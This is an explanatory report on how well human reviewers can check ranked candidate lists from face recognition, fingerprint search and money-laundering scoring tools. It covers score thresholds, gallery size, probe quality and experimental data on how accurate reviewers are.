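# How well people can check the factors behind ranked AI recommendations

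## What a ranked list is and what an investigator can check

A ranked list is the set of results that a search or scoring tool returns for one query, ordered from most to least likely by the tool's own score. Investigators in several trades work from such lists. Detectives receive faces that resemble someone caught on camera, fingerprint examiners receive prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene, bank analysts receive customers who may be laundering money, and engineers receive recent code changes that may have brought a service down. Each item on the list is a candidate, and a person has to decide which candidate, if any, is the right one. This step is usually called "human review". It matters because the organisations that use these tools know the software makes mistakes and expect the reviewer to catch them.

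### One search, from probe to decision

Court papers from *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an American lawsuit that followed a wrongful arrest for theft, record one such search in detail, and *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) goes through it step by step. A surveillance camera had filmed an unknown person stealing, and three stills were taken from the footage. A still of an unknown person that goes into a search is called the probe. The case file rates the picture quality as poor, but the search went ahead. The software compared the probe with a gallery, a database of faces with names attached. This one held about 49 million pictures: current and expired Michigan driving licences, state identity cards and arrest photographs. The software computed a similarity score for each comparison, kept the pictures that scored highest and ranked them by score. Two separate face-recognition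 engines did this, so the image analyst at the Michigan State Police received two lists of 243 candidates each.

An expired licence photograph of a man named Williams ranked ninth on one of the two lists. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. The analyst seems to have relied mostly on the list from the newer engine, saw several features that the probe and the old photograph had in common, and chose Williams as the "investigative lead", the candidate for detectives to pursue. Police arrested Williams, who was the wrong man. The analyst did not just take the top result, since eight other candidates ranked above him.

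British police divide the decision between two people, according to the Home Office's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025). A trained operator compares the probe with the many faces on the list and decides whether any of them matches. An investigating officer has a different task, which is to make further checks on the face the operator has already picked out.

"None of them" has to be a possible answer for both, since the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the British searches, explains that such a search generally has two settings. One is the number of candidates to return, and the other is a threshold, the score below which a picture stays off the list. With no threshold, the software returns its closest candidates even if they are all poor matches. A list that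 does not contain the right answer is called a target-absent list, and nothing on the screen marks it as one.

Fingerprint searches work in much the same way, except that the examiner does more to shape the query. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the usual steps in searching an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). An examiner first judges whether the mark is good enough to search. If the police already have a suspect whose prints are on file, the examiner compares those by hand, and a match makes the search unnecessary. Otherwise the examiner uploads the mark, turns it upright and, where the ridge flow makes it obvious, tells the system which finger or part of the palm to search. Then the examiner, the software or both mark the points where ridges end or fork, and the system looks for prints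 with a similar arrangement of points. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 candidates with the mark and records a hit or no hit.

Tools for detecting money laundering differ in that they have no probe. The software scores a bank's customers for a given month and lists them in order of score. Google Cloud's *Best practices for your investigation process* describes two ways to decide how far down the list to go. A bank can investigate as many of the top-scoring customers as its staff have time for, or everyone above a fixed score.

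Organisations accept these systems because nobody can do the search by hand. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of Michigan's 49 million pictures, working eight hours every day, would need more than 46 years to finish. At the same pace, a list of 243 takes about forty minutes. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, British forces search roughly 19 million custody photographs around 25,000 times a month.

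A reviewer can reject wrong candidates on a ranked list but cannot notice when the software has left out the right one. Gibb and Riemen point out that a fingerprint search can fail because the person was never fingerprinted or because the prints on file are bad, so after a "no hit" examiners often mark up the same print differently and search again.

### What the screen shows

Order is the only thing every list has, and lists vary widely in length. The FBI's system returned between 2 and 50 candidates, according to GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016). The National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 for British searches but added that real lists may be somewhat shorter.

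Ranked lists often show a score next to each candidate, in a form the designer chooses. The immigration face search covered by Home Office (2026) staff guidance labels each potential match High, Medium or Low. Google Cloud's money-laundering tool gives a number between 0 and 1, but *Collect model and risk governance artifacts*, published by Google Cloud, warns banks not to read it as the chance of money laundering or the chance that an investigation will succeed. Similarly, vendors develop fingerprint scores mainly to select candidates, not to express how strong the evidence is, according to *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation*, which describes work with such scores at the Netherlands Forensic Institute.

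A ranked list also includes the candidates themselves. In a face or fingerprint search, each candidate is an image that the reviewer can compare with the probe. A money-laundering score comes with only a customer number, so the analyst has to open the account to see any details.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025) note in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that many face-recognition systems also display any biographical details they hold, such as a candidate's criminal history. These details appear beside the photographs. A criminal record may interest a detective, but it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face.

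Some screens also list the factors behind a score. In the money-laundering tool, these are "feature families", groups of related measurements under a plain label. Google Cloud's *Understand prediction outputs* gives wire transfers, cash, cheques and cards as examples, along with the direction the money moved. Each family has a number showing how much it contributed to the customer's score. This kind of explanation, called a feature attribution, divides the model's score among the inputs.

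### Three checks under one name

"Human review" can refer to three different jobs, and someone who has done one of them has not thereby done the others.

One job is to check whether the candidate is the right one, such as the person in the still, the finger that left the mark, or the change that broke the service. The reviewer has the materials for this, at least in principle, in the two images, the account, or the code. Engineers are in the best position because they can often undo a suspect change and see whether the fault goes away, while a face examiner with a blurred still has no comparable test.

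An investigator can also check the reasons for a rank, which means checking both whether the stated factors are true and whether they produced the rank. This is a different task from checking the candidate. Suppose a bank customer appears near the top of the month's list with a high attribution for incoming wire transfers. The analyst opens the account and finds a dozen large transfers from companies with no visible business, with the money sent out again within days. These records confirm that the transfers exist and justify a closer look at the customer, but they don't show whether the transfers produced the rank.

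The analyst cannot tell from the output whether the wires put this customer near the top. The fields in Google Cloud's *AML output data model* are a customer number, a date, the risk score, the names of the feature families and a figure for each family. They do not include the individual measurements inside a family or what the score would have been without the wires, which the analyst would need for comparison. The figure may be accurate, but the analyst has to take it on trust, and could easily think they had verified the explanation after checking only the account.

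In the Michigan search, too, the analyst chose Williams because of features noticed in both pictures, but those features don't explain why the engine ranked an old photograph of him ninth and left a newer one off the list. Studying the pictures longer would not have explained it either. Fingerprint examiners are somewhat better placed, since they may have marked the ridge points themselves and so know what went into the search. But that doesn't tell them how a commercial algorithm turns those points into a score. The Dutch work on fingerprint scores treated the algorithm as a black box and studied only the scores it produced.

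The remaining job is to check whether the tool is reliable on cases like this one. Examining a single candidate, however closely, cannot show this. It takes many searches with known answers, on material that resembles the case, and the resemblance can be poor. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The photographers retook any picture in which a face was blurred, and even the selfies had to be in focus. The gallery held some 180,000 images, about a hundredth of the number that British police search in practice. The laboratory disclosed all this, and noted that the quality of probe images varies in real use and that the threshold may need adjusting to suit.

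Real probe images can be much worse. American forensic guidance that Merino and colleagues cite recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and treats the lower figure as sufficient only in ideal conditions. British police inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage of the inspectorate's report. An officer therefore can't assume that the laboratory's accuracy figures apply to a result from a blurred still, but can ask whether anyone has tested the software on images of similar quality.

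After the test showed that the software wrongly lists people from some demographic groups more often than others, the Home Office pointed to its "manual safeguards", under which a trained user and an investigating officer look at every potential match. But the laboratory had stated that the effect of operators' decisions on bias was outside the scope of its evaluation, so the test did not measure how many of the software's errors these reviewers catch.

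### Trust in the tool, and evidence from outside it

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Stewart and Kukucka describe it in forensic work as a point at which the technology "usurps rather than supplements" the examiner's judgment. Over-reliance is the act of accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Writers do not always separate the two, and Merino and colleagues treat automation bias as a result of over-reliance. The distinction matters because an examiner can have the bias without anyone noticing. An examiner who agrees with every top candidate will look competent as long as the top candidate is right. Over-reliance becomes visible only when the tool fails and somebody discovers the failure.

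The usual remedy is corroboration, which means evidence for a candidate that does not derive from the ranked list, such as a phone record that places the suspect at the shop or stolen goods in the suspect's flat. The Home Office treats search results as intelligence, not evidence, and requires officers to seek "additional corroborative lines of enquiry" before they act on a match.

A second opinion does not meet that definition, because it adds no new evidence. The Home Office's staff guidance tells officers who search immigration photographs that the High, Medium or Low score is "not definitive", and that they must decide for themselves and then confirm the decision with another officer. This is a sensible way to check the candidate, but the other officer is looking at a face that the same search supplied.

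In the bank's case, the wire transfers are evidence about the customer because they would exist without any list, but the model may have already used them to calculate the risk score. An analyst who cites the high score and the suspicious wires as separate evidence may be counting one fact twice. Documents showing where the money came from would add information the model did not have.

According to coverage summarised by Bot Mutiny, the police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a face-search result was only intelligence and required further enquiries before any enforcement action. Some did not always make enough enquiries to corroborate a potential match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result, and the inspectors judged that this had led to "inappropriate investigative action".

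## How the ranking is computed and what first place means

First place on a ranked list means that the candidate got a higher similarity score against the probe than anyone else in the gallery. The rank alone doesn't show whether that score is high enough to matter. That depends on how the software computes it, who is in the gallery and how good the probe is.

### From a photograph to a list of faces

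The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition software. Its lecture slides *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describe the steps of a face search. The software finds the face in the probe and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a vector, a row of often several hundred numbers. The system has already converted the gallery pictures in the same way, so it can compare the probe's vector with every gallery vector and compute a similarity score for each pair. It sorts the gallery by score and cuts the list off after a fixed number of candidates or at a threshold.

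One common score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a probe vector a and a gallery vector b, it is

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom cancels out their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. With vectors of only two numbers, a probe at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a candidate at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against a candidate at (1, 0), so the first candidate ranks higher. Real engines differ in detail. Grother marks detection, feature extraction and comparison as the steps that contain the vendors' intellectual property, so a police user can't normally look up the formula.

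Even with the formula, the numbers in a face vector would mean little to a reader. Developers train the network on many photographs of known people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give vectors that lie much closer together than those of different people. This training only constrains how the vectors lie relative to one another, so it doesn't assign a particular number to the width of the nose or the shape of the jaw. Rotating the whole set of vectors would change nearly every number but leave the cosine scores and the ranking the same.

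A user can therefore inspect the input and output of a face search, but not the steps in between. The user can look at the probe and check whether the software has picked out the right face in it. The user can also see the candidates' pictures, their order, sometimes their scores, and the setting that cut the list off.

### From a finger mark to a list of prints

A fingerprint search traditionally starts from marked ridge points, which people can see. The system stores each point's position and the direction of its ridge. The software then tries to align the mark's points with those of each print in the gallery, allowing for rotation and stretched skin, and gives the print a higher score the better the points match. Finally, it sorts the prints by score.

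An examiner can point to a ridge ending in the mark and look for the same ending in a candidate's print, but nobody can do this with an individual number in a face vector. This makes fingerprint candidates easier to check, but it doesn't show how strongly a matching feature suggests that both prints came from the same person. In *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, a 2017 review for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Thompson, Black and colleagues concluded that ridge patterns vary greatly between people, but that the scientific literature gives no adequate basis for assessing how rare any feature or set of features is. An examiner may therefore find ten matching features without having a measured estimate of how many other people share all ten.

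The visible points may also affect the ranking less than they seem to. NIST's *idemia+0008* (2026), a report card on a fingerprint algorithm from the French company Idemia, compares searches with and without features supplied alongside the image of the mark. Supplying the features did not increase the share of searches that ranked the right person first. The software evidently extracts what it needs from the image, so an examiner who has marked up a print can't assume that those marks put a candidate at the top.

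### Why there is always a first place

Grother calls a search without a threshold an "investigation" and a search with one an "identification". In his example, an investigation returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Applying a threshold of 3.0 reduces that list to one candidate.

An investigation list always has a first place, because sorting any set of scores puts one of them on top. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the top candidate is the stranger with the highest similarity score. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in such searches at 100%.

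The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) shows that a score threshold can filter out wrong top candidates. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images. The right person came first every time, with a score between 3,981 and 18,922. It also ran 3,914 searches for people whose pictures it had left out of the gallery, so the top candidate was always wrong. Those candidates scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 would have kept every correct top candidate and removed every wrong one.

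Lower thresholds produce more false matches. When the person searched for was not in the gallery, the software still returned at least one candidate in 1% of searches at a threshold of 2,343, in 5% at 2,010, and in all of them at 1,000. Very high thresholds begin to exclude correct matches, and at 7,727 the software missed 5% of the people who were in the gallery.

The gap was so clear partly because the probe images were good. Police have a reason to search without a threshold because a poor picture of the right person can score no better than a good picture of a stranger. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones. A threshold strict enough to exclude strangers would also exclude these true matches. However, the National Physical Laboratory notes that a missed recognition generally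 has little impact on the person in the probe image, while a false candidate may become a potential suspect.

Some systems let the operator move the threshold during the search. Grother gives an example based on Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police. With the threshold at 45, the search returns nothing. The operator can then lower it to 42, and two leads appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. At most one of them can be the person in the probe, and the original threshold had excluded both as not similar enough.

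### The chance that the top candidate is right

How often is the top candidate the right person? Without a threshold the answer needs only two quantities. Let p be the chance that the target is in the gallery at all, and h the chance that a target who is in the gallery ranks first. The top candidate is right only when both things happen, so the chance is

p × h

For example, if p = 0.3 and h = 0.9, the target is in the gallery in 300 of 1,000 searches and ranks first in 270 of those. A stranger ranks first in the other 30, and in the 700 searches where the target is not in the gallery. The top candidate is therefore the right person in 27% of all searches, although the software ranks the target first in 90% of searches where the target is in the gallery.

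Better software hardly changes this chance. If h rose from 0.9 to a perfect 1, as in the British laboratory's test, the chance would rise from 27% to 30%, and it can never exceed p.

With a threshold, some searches return nobody, and the useful question becomes how often the top candidate is right when there is one. Now h has to mean that the target ranks first and also passes the threshold. Two more quantities cover the ways in which a wrong person can come top:

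- w is the chance that, with the target in the gallery, a wrong candidate outranks the target and passes the threshold.
- q is the chance that a target-absent search returns someone anyway.

A search produces a right top candidate with probability ph. It produces a wrong one with probability pw if the target is present, plus (1 − p)q if the target is absent. The chance that a returned top candidate is right is the share of right ones among all of these:

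ph / (ph + pw + (1 − p)q)

Suppose, again for illustration, that the threshold lowers h to 0.85, and that w = 0.01 and q = 0.05. Out of 1,000 searches, 255 return the right person on top. In 3, a stranger ranks above a target who is in the gallery, and in 35, a stranger comes up although the target is absent. So 293 searches return a top candidate, who is the right person about 87% of the time. The other 707 return nothing, including 42 where the target was in the gallery. With the threshold, the police get 15 fewer correct first places, and the wrong ones fall from 730 to 38.

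The result still depends heavily on p:

| Chance that the target is in the gallery (p) | Top candidate right, no threshold (h = 0.9) | Top candidate right, with threshold (h = 0.85, w = 0.01, q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 47% |
| 30% | 27% | 87% |
| 70% | 63% | 96% |

Nobody knows p (the probability that the gallery includes the target) for a particular case, but investigators often know something about it. A gallery of driving licences probably includes most adults who live in the state and few visitors from abroad. A gallery of custody photographs includes only people the police have arrested. For fingerprints, p may often be low. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave working examiners lists that mostly lacked the right print. This kept the study realistic, because examiners in real casework find no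 match most of the time. Some of those searches must fail because the software or the examiner missed a target who was in the gallery, so the rate of "no hit" results is only a rough guide to p.

The formula gives an average over many searches, but a particular score can be more informative. In the British test, a first-place candidate with a score of 5,000 was always right, and one with a score of 2,000 was always wrong. A reviewer who sees only the order doesn't have that information. NIST makes the same complaint about the popular "hit rate", which measures how often the right person appears at or above a given rank and treats weak and strong matches in first place the same.

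### What NIST has measured

NIST reports two error rates for a search. The miss rate is the share of searches for a person in the gallery that fail to return that person. The false positive rate, q in the formula above, is the share of searches for a person not in the gallery that return somebody above the threshold.

Miss rates and false positive rates are now both very low for good photographs. SEN News' *NEC Aces NIST 1N Test* reports that in the NIST round of early 2024, the best algorithm on police arrest photographs found 99.88% of the people it should have found in a gallery of 12 million. The threshold was set so that 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a match. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC that July, with false positives held to 0.1%.

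Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that in the August 2025 round, the American company ROC failed to rank the right person first in "just below 0.001 percent" of no-threshold searches against 1.6 million faces. NIST normally prints these rates as fractions, so the true figure is more likely 0.001, or 0.1%. The newest round came out in August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first on arrest photographs, including the gallery of 12 million, and had cut its errors on visa and border pictures by more than 40% since 2025. The company's release does not include the error rates.

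Using the early-2024 figures of h = 0.9988 and q = 0.003, and with w too small to matter, a top candidate is right about 99% of the time if p is 0.3, and about 77% of the time if only one target in a hundred is in the gallery. In the second case, nearly a quarter of the people the search put forward would be the wrong people, even with some of the best software in the world and a strict threshold.

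By 2020 the best algorithms already missed only about 0.1% of people in a gallery of 12 million, but NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) linked such low rates to arrest photographs, which are taken with a cooperating subject and an official present. Detectives who search with a still from a shop camera are not using that kind of photograph.

Marks from crime scenes are harder to match. In July 2026 NIST had results for 22 algorithms on 285 marks from solved FBI cases, searched against about 1.6 million people. The best algorithm put the right person first for 99.3% of the marks, and Idemia's did so for 96.1%. Counting the top five candidates instead of only the first raised Idemia's figure by 0.4 percentage points, or one mark. When NIST applied a threshold, it chose one at which 10% of searches for people not in the database still returned someone, far looser than in the face tests.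 With p = 0.3 and that threshold, the top candidate from Idemia's software would be right about 80% of the time. Even this may overstate the software's accuracy, since somebody had managed to match the marks from solved cases, and harder marks may never get into such a collection.

### More people, more look-alikes

A close non-match is a wrong candidate who looks very similar to the probe. Larger galleries contain more of them, just as a person is more likely to find a lookalike in a city than in a village.

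NIST (2022) gives a formula for how false positives grow. The false match rate, or FMR, is the chance that two pictures of different people score above the threshold. If each comparison is independent and the gallery holds N people, the chance that a target-absent search returns at least one stranger is

q = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10 million, which sounds negligible. Against a gallery of 180,000, about 1.8% of target-absent searches would return a stranger. Against 12 million it would be about 70%, and against 49 million, the size of Michigan's gallery, more than 99%.

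The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how well the British laboratory's results would carry over to real police searches. At a threshold of 2,343, 1% of target-absent searches returned someone from a gallery of 180,000. If the formula held, about 65% of such searches would return someone from a gallery of 19 million custody photographs. It may not hold exactly, because according to NIST, false positives grow in step with gallery size for some algorithms and not for others. Even so, a police force that copies a threshold from a test on a small gallery has no reason to expect the same error rate on a larger one.

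A larger gallery also raises p, the chance that the gallery includes the right person. Adding every driver in the state to a set of arrest photographs brings in some offenders whom the police have never arrested, along with millions of strangers who might resemble the next probe. Whether this helps overall depends on whether the operators raise the threshold as the gallery grows.

The mix of people matters as well as the number. NIST's full formula adds up the risk over demographic groups, because an algorithm falsely matches people of the same sex, age and region of origin more often than people who differ in these respects. In an example from Grother, an algorithm with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.2% (1 in 500) had an actual rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. If p is 0.05 and the other illustrative values are unchanged,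 a top candidate would be right about 42% of the time at the first rate and about 97% of the time at the second, though the screen would look the same in both cases.

Identical twins, who Grother says make up 0.7% of Americans, are the extreme case. His slides show that algorithms score such pairs much as they score two pictures of one person. In the British test, which included one pair, the software never mistook one twin for the other because each twin's own picture scored higher, but comparisons between the twins also scored within the range typical of true matches. If only one twin had been in the gallery, a search for the other would probably have returned the wrong twin with a high score.

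A strong resemblance is weaker evidence when a search has produced it. If detectives suspect someone because of a phone record and then find that he looks like the man in the video, the resemblance would be a surprising coincidence if he were someone else. But software that searches 49 million pictures for the one most like the video is bound to find a strong resemblance, whether or not the man is among them. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) noted that similarity scores are higher in larger galleries because these contain more similar people. Dror and Wertheim argue that fingerprint examiners need a stricter standard of "sufficient similarity" for candidates from a large database, and that examiners have had to set it by intuition. They cite the mistaken fingerprint identification after the Madrid train bombings, in which a search of tens of millions of prints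 had found a remarkably similar one.

### What a poor probe does

A blurred or otherwise poor picture can make the search miss the right person, and it can also raise the scores of strangers. Grother shows a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high score against a sharper picture of somebody else. An image that small has lost much of the detail that distinguishes one face from another, but the network still has to produce a vector from it, and the training data may have included few images like it. In Grother's data, turning the head away from the camera also increased both misses and false positives. Merino and colleagues report that blur and very low resolution can increase false positives, and that lighting that is too bright, too dark or uneven can increase both kinds of error.

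A poor probe lowers h and raises w and q. Suppose h falls to 0.6, w rises to 0.05 and q rises to 0.3. With p still at 0.3, the chance that a returned top candidate is right drops from 87% to about 44%. These values are made up, and there is no general table for converting a given amount of blur into numbers like these.

Recent algorithms tolerate much worse images than older ones did. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms, using pictures from other years, many of them worse. His portrait came first with a high score even when the probe showed his face in shadow, tilted by 55 degrees or in full profile. With one picture, he fell outside the top 50. With another, only one algorithm found him, at rank 15, and with a third he came first but with a weak score. Searches using one man's photos are not a test, but the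 results suggest that current algorithms fail mainly on very bad images, which may well include surveillance stills. They also show the value of updating the software. One of the two engines in the Michigan search dated from 2011 and the other from about 2018.

Misses are also more likely when the gallery photograph is old, particularly for people who were young when it was taken. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers.

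Fingerprint matching is also much less accurate on poor prints than on clean ones. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports a miss rate of 0.03% for clean index-finger prints, with false positives at or below 0.1%. On the marks from FBI cases, an algorithm from the same company failed to put the right person first 3.9% of the time. That failure rate is more than 100 times the miss rate for clean prints, but the ratio is only indicative because the two tests used different galleries and different software.

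### Why "93%" is not a 93% chance of guilt

Similarity scores from different algorithms have no common scale. Grother ran a pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several face recognition algorithms. One from 2024 scored the pair 6803.72 and one from 2025 scored it 0.4118. Both results were strong matches, since fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people would have scored as high. A 2014 algorithm gave the pair a higher score than 0.4118, at 0.562, but this was a failed match because about 1 in 500 pairs of different people would have scored as high.

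A designer can show any of these numbers as a percentage, which will look like a probability but isn't one. A "93%" next to a candidate may be a cosine of 0.93, or it may mean that 93% of pairs of different people score lower. In the second case, about 3.4 million of Michigan's 49 million pictures would score at least as high. Even at the rate of 1 in 2 million that marked the strong matches for Lennon, about 24 pictures of strangers would pass.

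To turn a score into the chance that the candidate is the person in the probe, someone would have to know how often right and wrong candidates get that score with images of similar quality and a gallery of similar size. They would also need p, which the software can't calculate from the photograph. A candidate scored "93%" is a much better lead if the thief was probably a local driver than if the thief was probably a tourist.

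Even if a fingerprint search correctly identifies who touched a shop's door, that does not establish guilt, because the person may have been a customer.

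## How accurately people judge the candidates on a list

Researchers have mainly used faces to measure how well reviewers pick the right candidate from a list or reject the whole list. Most people in these experiments, including staff who did the job every day, made many mistakes, but specialist examiners did much better.

### Eight passport photographs

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software searches existing passport photos for faces like the applicant's, and a staff member checks whether any of them show the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task in an experiment, reported in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*.

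The researchers used real application photographs to search more than a million passport pictures, and kept the eight highest-scoring pictures of other people from each search. On half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. The other half were target-absent lists, which had no picture of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there. The eight faces appeared in random order, so rank could not sway participants as it might sway users of a real list.

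In the first experiment, 36 students had unlimited time for each list. They answered correctly on 45% of lists when the applicant was in their forties, 41% for teenagers and young adults, and 39% for children. The children's older photographs went back only about six years on average, compared with almost ten for the adults, but children's faces change faster.

Participants in the second experiment had 18 seconds per list. The 48 untrained students and members of the public got 47.6% of lists right. The 24 passport staff who check such lists as part of their job got 48.1%, although they had worked there for eight years on average. The seven facial examiners, specialists who make detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1%.

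Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the students and the ordinary passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. The two groups' work was therefore not worse than useless, but they scored lower because they so often picked the wrong person. One of the researchers wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) that the average person chose a wrong face 40% of the time. If that figure covers all the lists, about three-quarters of the errors were picking an innocent person, and the rest were answering "not there" when the applicant was on the list.

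The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was not on the list, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower than the other groups'. When the applicant was on the list, they chose someone else about 20 percentage points less often, but they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as the other groups.

These percentages don't carry over directly to real work, because half the lists contained the target. If p is now the share of lists that contain the target, the share of right answers is

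p × (hit rate) + (1 − p) × (correct rejection rate)

The hit rate is the share of target-present lists on which the reviewer picks the target, and the correct rejection rate is the share of target-absent lists on which the reviewer picks nobody. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, a reviewer who picked a wrong face on only 10% of target-absent lists would flag about 40 honest applicants for every fraudulent application received. Rare targets may also be harder to find, since people in laboratory photo identity checks cited by White and colleagues were worse at detecting mismatches when mismatches were rare.

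### Longer lists

Eight candidates is a short list. Italy's police system always returns 50 candidates, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026). The Michigan analyst in the Williams case had two lists of 243.

*Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) tested how list length affected inexperienced and experienced reviewers. With lists of 100, both groups picked more wrong people and found fewer targets, and reviewers were slower and less confident. According to the review of earlier work in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), the experienced reviewers were Australian government face examiners, and they saw lists of 10, 50 and 100.

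The response times suggest a reason, since accurate answers tended to come quickly. Reviewers who searched a list without finding a convincing face seem to have started guessing, a stage that Heyer and colleagues describe as prone to error. A reviewer who chooses someone after a long search may therefore have a weaker reason for the choice than one who recognised a face straight away.

However, a shorter list can leave out the right person. This rarely happens with good photographs, because the software nearly always ranks the right person near the top. With a poor surveillance still, the right person may be much further down. A longer list may then include the right face without making reviewers likely to pick it, because poor stills also give them the least detail to work with.

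### When the software finds better look-alikes

White and colleagues found higher error rates than earlier experiments in which people, rather than software, had picked the non-matching faces from small collections. The age of the photographs explains some of this difference, but only for lists that included the applicant. On lists without the applicant, error rates were probably higher because software searching a million passports finds strangers who look more like the applicant.

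Better software can make the reviewer's task harder in the same way. Argueta and colleagues summarise an experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer algorithms. Examiners using the newer algorithms' lists chose the right person less often when that person was on the list, and rejected the whole list less often when that person was missing.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured how this changes with the threshold. They took pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had scored as similar, and sorted them by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. The loosest thresholds allowed one false match per 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, and the strictest allowed one per 100,000 to 1 million. Then 801 untrained people judged twelve pairs each, nine of different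 people and three of the same person, without seeing the algorithm's score or decision.

The reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings as the same person, and 21% of those from the strictest. They also failed to accept a third of the true pairs. All the photographs were passport quality.

A stricter threshold helps a police force overall, even though, as Edakoth and colleagues warn, it makes human review less effective. Reviewers are more likely to accept each false match they see, but they see far fewer. Tightening the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99% of the false matches. If reviewers then accept about two and a half times as large a share of those that remain, the number of wrong pairs that pass both the software and the reviewers still falls by a factor of roughly 40.

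We can use the same rates to roughly estimate what a reviewer adds after a search. In the earlier example with a threshold, 1,000 searches returned 255 correct top candidates and 38 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepted 67% of the correct ones and 21% of the wrong ones would keep 171 and 8. The chance that an accepted candidate is correct would rise from 87% to about 96%, but the reviewer would also have rejected 84 correct candidates.

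Real searches may be harder to review than those in the experiment. In a gallery of 12 million, nearly every search for someone who isn't in it would return a stranger even at the experiment's strictest threshold, so a police force with a gallery that large would need a stricter one. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse on false matches rarer than 1 in a million, but could not find enough of them to test this.

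The researchers also found that reviewers accepted almost twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. They suggest that buyers consider this when choosing software. This is reasonable, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs at each level of strictness, so a few unusually similar pairs could account for much of the difference.

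### Specialists compared with algorithms

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared professionals, talented amateurs and software on the same 20 pairs of photographs, all chosen to be very difficult. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

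The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ratings that completely separate the two kinds of pair give 1.

| Group | Number of people | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, trained for faster and less rigorous comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
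| Super-recognisers, people with unusually high natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The differences among the top three groups were not statistically significant. On the same test, the scores of four algorithms rose from 0.68 for one from 2015 to 0.96 for the best one from 2017.

The gap between examiners and students in the table can't be attributed entirely to skill or training, because they worked under different conditions. The professionals and super-recognisers had three months and could use image software, while the students took the test in one session. But examiners often do have days or weeks for a comparison in casework, and the test measures what they can do with that time.

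Job titles did not reliably predict an individual's accuracy. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. Passport staff in the Australian experiment varied just as much, judging between 20% and 85% of lists correctly.

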